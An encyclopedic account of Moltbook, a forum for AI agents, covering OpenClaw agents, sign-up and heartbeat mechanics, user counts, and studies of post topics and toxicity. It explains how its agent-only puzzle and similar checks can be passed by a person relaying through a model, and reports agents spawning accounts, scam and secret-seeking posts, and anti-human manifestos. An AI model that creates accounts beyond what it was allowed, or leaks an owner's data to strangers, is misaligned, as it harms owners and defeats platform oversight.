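# Moltbook, the social network for AI agents launched in January 2026

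## What Moltbook was and how it began

Moltbook is an internet forum where AI agents post, comment and vote. An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides on actions and carries them out through software tools. Matt Schlicht, an American technology entrepreneur, opened the site on 28 January 2026. Its layout follows Reddit's. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, and other agents reply in threads under each post. Votes help decide how high a post appears and add up to a score for each agent, called karma. People may read everything but officially may not post or comment, and the homepage carries the line "Humans welcome to observe."

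Within about a week of its launch, the site's own counter had passed 1.5 million agents and Moltbook was international news. Some prominent people in technology saw it as an early stage of machines surpassing the people who made them, while others saw it as recycled science fiction. In March 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it was buying the site. Moltbook still runs, but with far less traffic than at the start.

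Thousands of people each brought to Moltbook an assistant they had set up themselves, with their own instructions and choice of model, and let these assistants interact with one another in public. This was new, although bots had written on social networks for years. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) notes that places where large numbers of agents interact under realistic conditions had hardly existed before. The paper's data on the site cover more than eight months.

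### Chatbots, agents and assistants

A language model takes in text and produces text. In a chatbot, the model replies to a person's message, then does nothing until the person sends another. A programmer can turn the same model into an agent by running it in a loop. A program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as reading a file, running a command or fetching a web page. The model still only writes text, but when its output names a tool, the program runs that tool, adds the result to the text so far and passes everything back to the model. This repeats until the output is a final answer instead of another tool request.

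The assistants that filled Moltbook are agents of this kind that people install for themselves. Most of them ran on OpenClaw, software installed on a laptop, a home server or a rented server. The owner, who sets up the agent and registers it on Moltbook, talks to it through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack or another chat app. The model usually runs elsewhere, in the data centre of a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The owner's machine holds the loop, the tools, the access to the owner's accounts and a folder of plain text files. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) names several of these files, including SOUL.md and USER.md, in which the owner configures the agent, and MEMORY.md, an optional file of notes kept between sessions. Moltbook has no access to any of them, so its readers see what an agent wrote but not the instructions behind it, which limits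 what they can infer from the posts.

People mostly wanted these assistants for chores. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* mentions sending emails, summarising an inbox, managing calendars, and booking and checking into flights. Unlike a chatbot, an assistant has its owner's login, so it can send an email as well as draft it. It can also start on a timer and look for something to do while its owner is asleep.

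Such a program can post on a website without using the page a person sees. When a person posts on a forum, the browser sends a short message to the site's server, and the text box and button are only there for the person's convenience. Many sites also publish an API, a documented set of messages that other programs may send directly. An agent able to run commands can send one with a single line. Moltbook therefore needed only an API and a page of written instructions, not special access to the assistants or a new version of their software. The owner passed on the instructions by sending the agent a link, as the programmer Simon Willison describes in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026). However, when a server receives a correctly formed message, there is no simple way to determine whether a model, a ten-line script or a person at a keyboard composed it.

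### From WhatsApp Relay to OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of the assistant software on 24 November 2025, two months before the forum launched. His announcement on the OpenClaw site says it began as a weekend project called "WhatsApp Relay". It then became Clawd, a pun on a lobster's claw and Anthropic's model Claude, and by January it was called Clawdbot. The software was free, anyone could download and change the code, and it spread fast among people willing to put up with a fiddly installation.

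Then Anthropic's legal team asked for a different name. On 27 January 2026, after a 5 a.m. brainstorm on the chat service Discord, Clawdbot became Moltbot, a reference to how lobsters moult to grow. Steinberger found the name awkward to say, and on 30 January he changed it to OpenClaw, this time after a trademark search. By then, more than 100,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub had starred, or bookmarked, the project, and two million people had visited its website in a single week.

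The forum's name combines Moltbot and Facebook, as The Week's *Moltbook* explains. Schlicht happened to launch it during the three days when the software was called Moltbot. Because of the renaming, articles from the same week refer to the same program as Clawdbot, Moltbot or OpenClaw.

### An AI builds the site

Schlicht ran Octane AI, a company that sells product quizzes and shopping assistants to online merchants, and had an OpenClaw assistant named Clawd Clawderberg. According to *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI's latest Pandora's box* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Schlicht gave the instructions and watched the agent build Moltbook from scratch. Schlicht said on X that he "didn't write one line of code" for it. Programmers call this vibe coding. A person describes what a program should do and a model writes the code, often without anyone reading it closely. Three days after the launch, it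 came out that Moltbook's database was open to outsiders.

Schlicht told the New York Times that he started Moltbook because his assistant deserved a purpose beyond to-do lists and email. Lichtenberg also raises a possible commercial motive, since Octane AI sells agents and Moltbook was a very good advertisement for them.

The site was fairly conventional. Agents could post in communities called submolts or create their own. In m/todayilearned, one of the early submolts, agents shared technical tricks, such as how to operate an owner's Android phone remotely. DW describes another, m/blesstheirhearts, as a place for affectionate complaints about the humans the agents work for. Every new agent joined five submolts by default, including these two and the catch-all m/general.

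### The first four days

For *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, David Holtz (2026) downloaded the site's posts and comments through the API on the morning of 31 January. He counted one post on 27 January, 44 on the 28th, about 400 on the 29th and about 7,400 on the 30th. The single post on the 27th is probably why some papers give that day as the launch. His total of 13,875 posts implies about 6,000 more in the first eleven and a half hours of the 31st, so posting was still accelerating when his data end.

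The jump on the 30th came the day the site got wide attention, and it seems to have come from people who had just read about Moltbook and sent their agents to try it. About 57,600 comments and 4,464 new submolts appeared that day, and the new submolts made up 98% of all that existed by the following morning. Most submolts were empty. Only 486 of 4,532 had received a post, and 67.8% of all posts were in m/general.

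### Registered agents and active agents

Much of the confusion about Moltbook's size comes from mixing up registered agents and active agents. Registered agents are all the accounts that exist, while active agents, as Holtz uses the term, are those that have posted or commented at least once. The homepage displays the number of registered agents, and news stories repeated it. Researchers who download the posts count active agents, because accounts that never write don't appear in the data.

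From the beginning, Moltbook's homepage counted many more agents than had written anything. A screenshot in Willison's post of 30 January shows 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts. The next morning, Holtz found only 6,159 agents that had written anything. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the homepage count passed one million within the first week. It had passed 1.6 million by 5 February, according to Fortune (2026).

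De Marzo and colleagues found that close to 124,000 agents posted or commented in the busiest week of the launch period, only about 8% of the 1.5 million registered in early February. Dividing Holtz's count of 6,159 active agents by the same 1.5 million gives 0.4%, but this understates participation because the site grew rapidly in the days between the two counts.

Registering an account took little more than a request to the API, and in the early days nothing stopped a script from sending that request repeatedly. Researchers at the security firm Wiz examined the exposed database and found about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million accounts. That is an average of about 88 accounts per owner, but probably hardly any owners had close to that number, since a few people with scripts could have created most of the accounts.

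By its own count, Moltbook had 2,895,874 registered agents on 6 June 2026, of which 206,839 were "human-verified". The label appears to mean that a person has claimed the account through a post on X. It does not show that an AI writes the posts. The other 2.7 million or so accounts had no such owner on record. Most of the agents had registered before 29 March. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) includes a homepage screenshot that shows more than 2.8 million agents and about 1.5 million posts, and it must predate 29 March, by which time the site had 2.36 million posts.

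The number of active agents levelled off just as early. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found 175,036 of them up to 29 March, Gautam and colleagues 175,886 up to 14 April, and De Marzo and colleagues 184,909 up to 6 October. These are separate collections with different gaps, so small differences between them mean little. Even so, it seems that around 95% of the agents that had ever written anything by October did so within about two months of the launch. (De Marzo and colleagues put their total at about 12% of registered accounts, but that sets an October count of active agents against a February count of registrations. Against the June count it is about 6%.)

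Most of them also didn't stay. The weekly number of active agents fell to less than a tenth of its peak, and by October only a few tens of agents a day were writing for the first time. The site was then receiving roughly 10,000 posts a day, about half the median that Gautam and colleagues give for March and April. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) applied a stricter test than a single post or comment, keeping only accounts that were at least 15 days old and had at least ten posts and comments, among other criteria. That left 30,076 agents, of which 7,646 had been active in two or more calendar weeks. The smaller figure is probably a better starting point for estimating how many agents had any lasting presence on Moltbook than any of the numbers in the millions.

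Even so, De Marzo and colleagues collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments, although about half of the comments were on 33,578 posts that spam bots had flooded. Counting active agents does not establish who was writing. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* acknowledges that its data cannot distinguish an agent acting on its own from one directed by a person, or from a person operating the account by hand.

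### Main dates

- 24 November 2025: Steinberger publishes the first version of the assistant software.
- 27 January 2026: Clawdbot becomes Moltbot.
- 28 January: Schlicht opens Moltbook.
- 30 January: Moltbot becomes OpenClaw, and posting on Moltbook takes off.
- 31 January: 404 Media reports that Moltbook's database is open, and the site goes offline for repairs.
- 2 February: Wiz publishes its findings on the database.
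- 9 February: posting spikes, with 371,085 posts in one day by the count of Gautam and colleagues.
- 14 February: Steinberger announces a move to OpenAI.
- Mid-February: Moltbook introduces a puzzle meant to keep humans from posting.
- 10 March: Meta announces the purchase of Moltbook, with Schlicht and the co-founder Ben Parr to join its Superintelligence Labs, according to Sobhan (2026), in *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*.
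- 30 August: the OpenClaw Foundation releases OpenClaw 2.0.

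## How an agent joined, read and posted

Willison's screenshot of the homepage on 30 January shows three steps for putting an agent on Moltbook. The owner sends the agent a link to Moltbook's skill file, the agent signs up and sends back a claim link, and the owner posts on X to verify ownership.

### Signing up

OpenClaw's plug-ins, called skills, are folders of written instructions that sometimes include scripts. The main file in each is SKILL.md. Moltbook's SKILL.md mixed explanations with commands that the agent could run as written. The first commands made a folder on the owner's machine and downloaded four files into it, including SKILL.md itself and a routine for later visits. Other commands registered an account, read posts, wrote posts and comments, and created submolts.

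When an agent registered, it received an API key, a secret string that it included in later requests to identify its account. Li (2026) points out in *The Moltbook Illusion* that a person with an agent's key could post as that agent. Moltbook reset all the keys during its shutdown at the start of February, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

Claiming ties the agent's account to its owner's X account. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy of one agent per person, which Moltbook enforces through ownership of an X account. This can't have worked very well in the first weeks, since Li reports that one person's account could control hundreds of agents. Wilson and colleagues also mention online reports of agents that created other agents and got them through the claiming process, but they give no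 count.

### The heartbeat

OpenClaw's timer, called the heartbeat, brought a new member back to Moltbook. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), it goes off every 30 minutes by default, or every hour for owners who connect through an Anthropic login. OpenClaw then prompts the model to read a checklist, HEARTBEAT.md, and raise anything that needs attention. The list might cover the owner's inbox and calendar as well as Moltbook. If nothing needs attention, the model replies HEARTBEAT_OK, and OpenClaw discards the reply without notifying the owner.

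Moltbook's skill file included an instruction for the agent to add an entry to this checklist. The entry, which Willison quoted on 30 January, applied only if at least four hours had passed since the last Moltbook check. The agent was then to fetch the site's current heartbeat instructions, follow them, and save the time of the visit.

This probably explains why published figures for the interval disagree. Schlicht told NBC News that agents checked Moltbook about every 30 minutes, which is the default setting of OpenClaw's timer. Four hours was the minimum gap between visits to the site. If an agent visits at noon, the timer still goes off every half hour, but each time the model compares the clock with the saved time and skips the Moltbook entry. It visits again at 4:00, or at 4:30 if the saved time is a few seconds short of four hours old at 4:00. An agent that followed the file would visit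 five or six times a day, not the 48 times that a 30-minute interval implies.

Four hours is therefore the better figure for the first weeks. Li, whose data cover fourteen days, also describes a cycle of at least four hours, set by the skill file. Moltbook could change its instructions at any time, so this figure may not hold for the summer or autumn.

Even in February, nothing enforced the four-hour interval. It was a line of text that the model was supposed to follow. An owner could edit it, set up a separate schedule or tell the agent to check the site immediately. Wilson and colleagues had their agents visit every 20 minutes. Li treats irregular timing as a sign that a person was prompting the agent, which only makes sense if most unprompted agents kept to some regular schedule.

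Some agents posted about the timer. *What Software Engineering Looks Like to AI Agents?* (2026) includes an agent's post about its first automated heartbeat. The agent was running on "a Pi", presumably the cheap Raspberry Pi computer.

### What the model had in its context

Wilson and colleagues ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week in spring 2026 and published the files that controlled them. The researchers wrote their own routine for the agents to follow on each visit, but it used the same API as other agents, so it gives a good idea of what an agent does there.

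The agent first requests its home page, checks its notifications and replies to comments on its own posts. Next it requests the 25 newest posts and picks three to comment on. It upvotes posts and comments, follows agents it has upvoted several times, and writes a post of its own if it has something to say. Last, it saves the time of the visit. Under the default rules, an agent may also decide to do nothing.

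A model makes all of these choices by continuing a long text. The text starts with the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions. OpenClaw includes the personality file, SOUL.md, in this prompt. The default version opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." and encourages the agent to have opinions and to find things amusing or boring. Nine of the thirteen agents used this default, and many owners on Moltbook probably never changed it either.

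A second file, AGENTS.md, contains working rules. Its default version has the model begin each session by reading SOUL.md, then USER.md, which describes the owner, then its notes from today and yesterday. The model also reads MEMORY.md, its long-term notes, but only in the main session, where it chats with its owner. The stated reason is to keep personal details away from strangers.

However, *Agents of Chaos* explains that ordinary heartbeats run in the main session too. An agent that visits Moltbook on a heartbeat therefore probably has its long-term notes and recent conversation with its owner in the same context as the strangers' posts it fetches. Something the owner said about work that morning could influence a comment the agent posts that afternoon, even if the owner never asked it to comment. An owner can avoid this by using a scheduled job that runs in a separate session.

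The default AGENTS.md also instructs an agent to ask its owner before posting publicly. An owner who has told the agent to join a forum has presumably given permission, but the model has to infer this from two sets of instructions.

The agent lacks a full record of what it has read. Posts it fetches stay in its context window, the most text the model can take in at once, until the window fills up. OpenClaw then compacts the session, replacing the older part with a summary. In the experiment, the window held 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the Gemini and Claude models and 128,000 for GPT-5.4. A post in *What Software Engineering Looks Like to AI Agents?* warns that agents lose state at every compaction unless they write a small checkpoint first.

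*Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* describes OpenClaw agents as stateless between sessions, with memory files too small to hold a full browsing history. This is right, but a session can last a long time. Wilson and colleagues kept one session going across many visits, so their agents could still have had the exact text of posts from several earlier visits. An agent whose owner had just restarted it would have had only its memory files.

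The effect of this missing history is unclear. Wilson and colleagues gave two agents cautious rules, and the one without memory posted or commented in 11 submolts, compared with 4 for the one with memory. They suggest that an agent without memory can't get attached to a community. But when they gave two agents permission to act freely, the one without memory posted or commented in 5 submolts and the one with memory in 8. Each condition had only one agent, so chance could easily explain both results.

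Like a human visitor, an agent can see other accounts' posts but not the files or the model behind them.

### How the feed and karma selected posts

At the October rate of roughly 10,000 posts a day, the 25 newest posts cover less than four minutes of activity. On 9 February, the busiest day, they would have covered about six seconds. An agent that read 25 posts every four hours in October would have seen about 1.5% of new posts, and which ones it could reply to depended mostly on exactly when it checked the site.

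Li found that in Moltbook's first two weeks, 85.9% of first contacts between agents came through new posts, and the rest through routes such as mentions, direct messages and trending posts. Li had to infer this from posts and comments, because Moltbook keeps no record of which posts an agent has seen.

Karma affects the order of posts in feeds ranked by popularity, but not in feeds that show the newest posts first. A few posts received nearly all the upvotes. Li cites Tunguz's crawl of nearly 100,000 posts, which found a Gini coefficient of 0.979 for upvotes, where 0 means that every post gets the same number and 1 means that a single post gets them all. De Marzo and colleagues found similarly lopsided popularity in a much larger dataset. They also found that attention to a post faded with time, much as it does on forums for people, but that, unlike on those forums, upvotes rose less than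 proportionally with the size of a discussion.

An agent also loses nothing by upvoting, and the routine that Wilson and colleagues wrote told agents to upvote everything they found interesting. Some upvotes involved no reading. For Tenable's *undercover on moltbook* (2026), a researcher at the security company built a small program that could, among other things, upvote random comments.

Submolts are supposed to sort posts by subject, but many agents hardly used them. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never left m/general.

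### Can software predict where an agent will go next?

Sites for people usually choose posts with recommendation algorithms, which guess what a user will like from what that user and others have done. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, from June 2026, tests whether these algorithms can predict which submolts an agent will take part in next. It uses 2.4 million posts and 992,000 comments from 27 January to 30 March, taken from the archive that Gautam and colleagues collected.

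The study kept the 79,643 agents with at least five posts and comments, along with 5,406 submolts. It trained the algorithms on data from the first nine weeks. For each agent active in the tenth week, the algorithms then ranked the submolts it had not yet used. The study compared each ranking with the submolts where the agent then posted or commented for the first time. The table gives the average share of these new submolts that appeared in an algorithm's top ten.

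| Method | What it relies on | Share found in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| ItemKNN | submolts that the same agents tend to use | 2.36% |
| LightGCN | the network linking agents and submolts | 2.36% |
| TopPopular | total activity in each submolt | 2.32% |
| SASRec | the order in which an agent used submolts | 2.32% |
| BPR-MF | a learned profile of each agent | 1.53% |
| UserKNN | other agents with similar histories | 1.52% |
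| HybridMF | a learned profile plus the text of past posts | 1.31% |
| ContentBased | the text of past posts | 0.56% |
| Random | nothing | 0.00% |

The differences among the top four methods are not statistically significant. TopPopular offers every agent the same list, minus the submolts that agent has already used, and it did about as well as the most elaborate methods. The four methods that estimate a particular agent's preferences did significantly worse than ItemKNN.

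An obvious objection is that the algorithms had very little to learn from. The average agent in the filtered data had used only about two submolts. But the gap didn't close for busy agents. Among the 1,228 agents with at least 100 posts and comments in the training period, BPR-MF found 0.24% of new submolts and ItemKNN 0.84%. (Everything scores lower here because busy agents have already used the easiest guesses.)

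When the study weighted each agent's activity in a submolt by the karma it had earned there, TopPopular rose from 2.32% to 5.30% and ItemKNN from 2.36% to 5.58%, but the weighting barely changed BPR-MF. So votes carry some information about where agents go, perhaps because the weighting discounts submolts full of spam that no one upvotes. Some of the gain may be spurious, because the archive holds several downloads of many posts and the study kept only the latest, whose karma could include votes from the test week.

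The study also tried the short descriptions on agents' profiles and found them nearly useless, with 0.11% of new submolts in the top ten. These descriptions are a poor substitute for the agents' personality files, however. About 37% of the agents had no description, and the typical description was 33 characters long, while SOUL.md runs to many paragraphs. Wilson and colleagues found that changing SOUL.md had a large effect on how their agents wrote.

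None of the algorithms in the study got steadily worse at prediction when trained on four weeks of Moltbook data and tested one to four weeks later. On sites for people, predictions usually get worse as the training data age, because tastes change.

The study hypothesises that agents have weaker personal preferences than people. That may be true, but the study's design doesn't establish it. The test left out submolts an agent had already used, so it ignored agents that return to the same place week after week, where a stable preference would be easiest to see. The study also didn't run the same nine methods on a comparable forum for people. Scores can be low for people too. LightGCN found 3.2% of new submolts in its top 20 on Moltbook, and its published result for books on Amazon is also only a few per cent. The results do suggest that Moltbook would gain little from giving each agent its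 own recommendations, at least with these methods.

### Sending the comment, and the puzzle

Once the model has written a comment, the agent sends it to the server with its API key. Until mid-February 2026, this was enough to post it. The Tenable researcher registered several accounts with the home-made program and posted through them. The researcher half expected a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to keep bots out, but had not yet encountered one.

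By then, X users had widely shared a screenshot of a CAPTCHA that supposedly required Moltbook agents to click a button 10,000 times to prove they weren't human. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* lists it among the popular posts about the site that turned out to be fake.

When an agent submits a post or comment, the server may reply with an arithmetic problem, usually about lobsters, with stray symbols scattered through the words. An invented example is "a lob^ster sw[ims twel-ve me/ters and th]en thr^ee more". The agent has to remove the symbols, find the two numbers and the operation, and send back the answer to two decimal places, here 15.00. According to Wilson and colleagues, in spring 2026 an agent had five minutes to answer and was suspended after ten failures. Nobody else can see a comment until the agent solves the problem, so an agent's own log may contain more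 comments than the site shows.

A patient person can easily solve one of these puzzles by hand in five minutes. Doing so for a hundred comments would be tedious, and a simple script that can't read the question would fail. But a person who has both a script and a model can avoid solving the puzzles by hand. The person types the comment, and the script submits it, passes the puzzle to the model and returns the number. The model never needs to see the comment, and the server receives exactly what it would have received from an agent.

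*aCAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this weakness in five other tests meant to admit only AI, and Moltbook's test shares it. The paper also states that no platform for agents checked its users at all, but Moltbook was doing so by the time the paper appeared in March. It proposes a series of linked questions with a time limit too short for people. This would shut out a person answering by hand and a script that only forwards a single question, but a person could still have a real agent take the test and then dictate what it posts.

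In a later paper, *Proof-of-Agentness*, two of the same researchers try only to establish that a language model took part in an interaction (Xu and Li, 2026). Eight models answered 96.5% of their challenges correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens. The challenges could help against spam, since a script that floods a site would have to pay for a model each time. But a person can write a comment and have a model solve the challenge, so passing doesn't show who wrote the comment.

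Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents by their behaviour on shopping websites, using 720 visits by people, simple bots and agents. Their classifiers were right 95.8% of the time on average. This method would be harder to use on Moltbook, because a request sent straight to its API involves no browser, so there are no clicks or scrolling to analyse.

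## What the agents wrote

Most of what agents posted in Moltbook's first days was small talk, opinion, technical notes and advertising. By Li's count, the lobster religion, manifestos against humans and private languages reported in the news together accounted for less than 2% of posts.

### Topics and toxicity to 31 January

*Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 44,376 posts from before 1 February into nine topics. Almost a third were socialising, including many agents' first posts. One agent wrote, "Another check-in from the main session! Happy to be here!" A fifth were abstract opinions and puzzles. In one, an agent fixes a bug on Mars and asks whether the bug is fixed during the 20 minutes the patch takes to reach Earth. Technical posts made up 12%. In one, an agent reported that Moltbook was rejecting comments sent with a valid API key and suggested a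 fix. Posts about the agents' own memory, consciousness or existence made up 11%.

The study also gave each post one of five toxicity ratings. Nearly three quarters were rated Safe, including one that says, "My human is sleeping. I'm awake, researching, building." The next level, Edgy, covers boasting and mild provocation, such as an agent from Manaus announcing that it was "here to dominate". Toxic posts contain insults or harassment. One mocks KingMolt, an agent that had declared itself ruler of the site. Manipulative posts put pressure on the reader, sometimes as part of a sales pitch. One reads, "Join the Church of MEOWL. When Skynet rises, holders shall be spared." (Skynet is the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.) Malicious posts include scams and attempts to obtain secrets.

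Two researchers labelled the topic and toxicity of 381 randomly chosen posts by hand. On the first 100, their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.82 for topics and 0.44 for toxicity. They rewrote their guidelines and reached 0.80 for topics and 0.71 for toxicity on the remaining posts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then labelled the same posts, matched the human labels 91.86% of the time, and was used to label the full set.

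That is good enough for the large categories, but it is weak evidence about the rare ones, because a sample of 381 should contain only about five malicious posts and five political ones. The model could have misclassified most of these without much effect on its overall accuracy.

A bigger problem is that an agent named Hackerclaw published 4,535 nearly identical posts around the slogan "AI Agents United – No more humans", about 10% of all the posts in the data. The Spam category is supposed to cover flooding, but it contains only 1,496 posts, so GPT-5.2 must have put at least about 3,000 of Hackerclaw's posts under other topics. A model that classifies each post by its text can easily make this mistake, because the text doesn't show how many times the post has been repeated.

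The flood probably also explains the hour with the most toxic posts. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 31 January, agents published about 7,500 posts, of which 4,995 had one of the three highest toxicity ratings. That hour accounts for 61% of all such posts in the data. Without it, the share of posts with those ratings falls from 18.6% to about 8.8%.

Jiang and colleagues found that busier hours were generally more toxic, with a correlation of 0.77, and compared the agents to people who lose their individual judgement in a crowd. A simpler explanation is that the quietest hours came mostly in the first days, when few people knew about the site, and the busy ones came after spammers had found it.

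*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) drew its themes from the posts rather than fixing them in advance. (This Li is not the author of *The Moltbook Illusion*.) Software grouped the titles of about 106,000 English posts, collected up to 4 February, into 150 clusters, which the researchers sorted by hand into six themes: agents' identity, tools, markets, community, security and help for humans. These overlap heavily with the nine topics above. The posts were mostly neutral in tone.

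### The same labels on 2.5 million posts and comments

Both datasets end within eight days of the launch. *Attraction, Not Adaptation (2026)* notes that most studies of the agents' language used only the earliest snapshots. By 6 May, its dataset held 3.1 million posts, about 70 times as many as Jiang and colleagues labelled.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) extended the nine topics and five toxicity levels to 394,221 posts and 2,100,589 comments from a collection that runs to 9 March. A model turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The paper computed 20 typical embeddings for each label from the 44,376 posts that already had labels, and gave each new text the label of the nearest one.

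| Topic | Posts to 31 January | Posts and comments to 9 March |
|---|---|---|
| Socialising | 32.4% | 8.2% |
| Viewpoint (abstract opinions) | 20.3% | 21.4% |
| Technology | 11.8% | 20.7% |
| Identity | 11.1% | 22.5% |
| Promotion of projects | 10.0% | 16.9% |
| Economics (tokens, tips, trading) | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| Spam | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Politics | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Others | 0.6% | 0.01% |

| Toxicity level | Posts to 31 January | Posts and comments to 9 March |
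|---|---|---|
| Safe | 73.0% | 39.2% |
| Edgy | 8.4% | 33.3% |
| Toxic | 10.4% | 3.1% |
| Manipulative | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Malicious | 1.4% | 7.2% |

The later figures are much less reliable than the earlier ones. The paper gives no accuracy figure for the new labels. It also states that two human experts annotated all 44,376 original posts, but people labelled only 381 of them and GPT-5.2 labelled the rest. Any mistakes GPT-5.2 made, including those about Hackerclaw, therefore carried over into the new labels.

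The method also gives every label the same number of points, however rare the label is. The 633 malicious posts got 20 points, and so did the 32,399 safe ones. This may have pulled too many ordinary texts towards the rarer label. Some of the results look wrong. Only 0.22% of political items are labelled Safe in the extended data, compared with 39.74% in the original, and it is hard to believe that only about one political item in 450 was free of even mild provocation. The malicious share of economic items also rose, from 6.3% to 48.5%.

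Some of the change is probably real. Agents introduce themselves only once, so socialising should become less common as a site ages. Comments also differ from posts, and the earlier data included no comments. But the table is weak evidence that Moltbook became five times as malicious between January and March.

The finding that a few accounts wrote much of the worst material is easier to believe. Ten of the 30,528 authors produced 20.5% of the items at the three highest levels. The most prolific of them mostly posted near-copies of the same comments. Together, the ten received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

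Zerhoudi and colleagues also labelled fewer than a third of the 1.3 million posts they collected. They report that 64.1% of the posts in m/general were automated commands to mint (create) units of a cryptocurrency token. That is about 533,000 posts, or 41% of everything posted by 9 March. The labelled data can't include most of these, since its Economics category has only 208,468 items.

Minting posts are short commands. The example in *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) consists of a few code-like fields that request 100 units of a token called CLAW. The paper reports one identical command posted 2,411 times under 136 agent names. By early March, the most common posts on Moltbook were probably minting commands, meant for another program to count.

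### Duplicates, templates and loops

Copying was widespread even before large-scale minting began. Holtz, whose data end on the morning of 31 January, found that 34.1% of messages (posts and comments combined) were exact duplicates. He reports that seven templates made up 16.1% of all messages, but the counts he lists for them add up to 9,639, or about 7.5% of his roughly 129,000 messages. The 16.1% may be a mistake or may be based on a different total.

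The most copied message, with 2,623 copies, is a complaint about drowning in text and about the resources that GPUs consume. Two versions of "the president has arrived!", with 2,765 copies together, advertise a memecoin, a cryptocurrency built around a joke or a celebrity. Another message, with 1,521 copies, offers other agents a way to make money and mentions using an owner's wallet. The messages that start "this hits different" (1,557 copies) and "interesting question" (625) could be replies to almost any post. The last of the seven, with 548 copies, announces a challenge that seems to involve drug research.

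Holtz also counted short sequences of words, including repeats within a single message. The repeated phrase "i am so gay" produced about 81,000 matches, and a request to send ETH (the currency of the Ethereum network) or something compatible with it produced about 43,500. One long comment can contribute thousands of matches, so these figures don't measure how many messages contained each phrase.

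A language model can fall into such a loop without anyone intending it. It picks each word based on the text so far, and once a phrase has appeared several times in a row, the most likely continuation is often the same phrase again. But a person can also paste in a repeated phrase, and Holtz could not tell which had happened.

After Holtz removed exact duplicates, only 0.20% of the message pairs he sampled shared more than half of their combined vocabulary. Agents or scripts were therefore copying messages word for word instead of rephrasing them. This points to scripts, since a model writing a new comment each time would usually vary the wording.

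### "My human" and the trouble with keywords

Agents used the phrase "my human" for their owners in about 9.4% of the messages Holtz studied. Li found it in 17.2% of content before the shutdown at the start of February and 4.4% after the restart. Moltbook's skill file suggested posting about helping "your human", so the phrase's popularity reveals little about the agents.

Holtz found language about identity or the self in 68.1% of unique messages, about six times the share of posts that Jiang and colleagues put under Identity. The difference comes largely from Holtz's keywords, which an AI assistant proposed after reading samples. They include "consciousness" and "sentient", but also "think", "feel", "being", "mind" and "experience", so a message like "I think the server is down" would count. His memory category has the same problem because it includes common programming words such as "log",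 "session", "state" and "store".

Zhang and colleagues also used keywords to count 99,952 mentions of governance and 99,379 of the economy in nine days of data. They treat these mentions as signs that the agents built institutions, but a mention of a rule or a token is weak evidence of that.

### What rose to the top

Voting on Moltbook made a few unusual posts very visible. By 31 January the most upvoted post was "A Message from Shellraiser", with 316,857 upvotes. In it, an agent presents itself as a leader and treats participation in the site as a form of loyalty. Another agent, KingMolt, responded with rival claims to be the ruler. Both had cryptocurrency tokens named after them, and several other posts in the top ten promoted such tokens. Seven of the ten most upvoted posts were also among the ten most downvoted.

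Only 12,684 agents had created a post or a submolt by then, so scripts probably cast most of these votes. In the data that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected up to March, no post has more than 7,858 upvotes. Moltbook may have removed the votes or the posts in the meantime. A visitor who sorted by popularity at the end of January saw posts about kings and coins, but the typical post was a greeting with few votes.

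### The four viral themes

Li searched for keywords associated with each theme that made Moltbook famous and compared their shares before the shutdown and after the restart.

| Theme | Before the shutdown | After the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 10.2% | 4.0% |
| Private languages | 0.75% | 0.48% |
| Crustafarianism | 0.51% | 0.18% |
| Manifestos against humans | 0.43% | 0.06% |

The keyword matches also include posts that mock a theme or merely mention it, so these figures are rough. Li suspects that people started most of the themes and reads the declines as support for this. But more than 37,000 agents first posted in the later period, and the declines may reflect these agents writing about other things.

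Consciousness was the only common topic of the four. A few hours after its owner set it up, an agent called Minou described its start as "No childhood, no gradual awakening. Just: nothing, then something." It asked older agents whether the memory gaps between sessions were the strangest part of existing. Others asked whether an agent is still the same one after its owner switches it to a new model. Zhang and colleagues put consciousness and agency at 12.9% of posts, so three studies with different definitions have all found a share of roughly a tenth.

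*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* asked agents to describe what they post. One answered that Moltbook was for "things I can't put in a tourism post about a noodle shop". Another divided most posts on the site into "technical flex, community belonging, or idea trading", which is a reasonable summary. Several said their own posts were more thoughtful or better grounded than other agents'. They had been asked what made them different, so one would expect a model to answer roughly this way, and the answers are weak evidence about the posts themselves.

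Crustafarianism, the religion of the Church of Molt, began on 29 January with the announcement "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain." *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) mentions five tenets and a scripture called "The Book of Molt". In Crustafarian theology, consciousness is a kind of moulting, an agent survives through backups of its SOUL.md file, and the deity is a lobster named Lorb. Zhang and colleagues counted about 50 submolts on religious subjects, including one for Crustafarianism with 153 posts and 51 subscribers.

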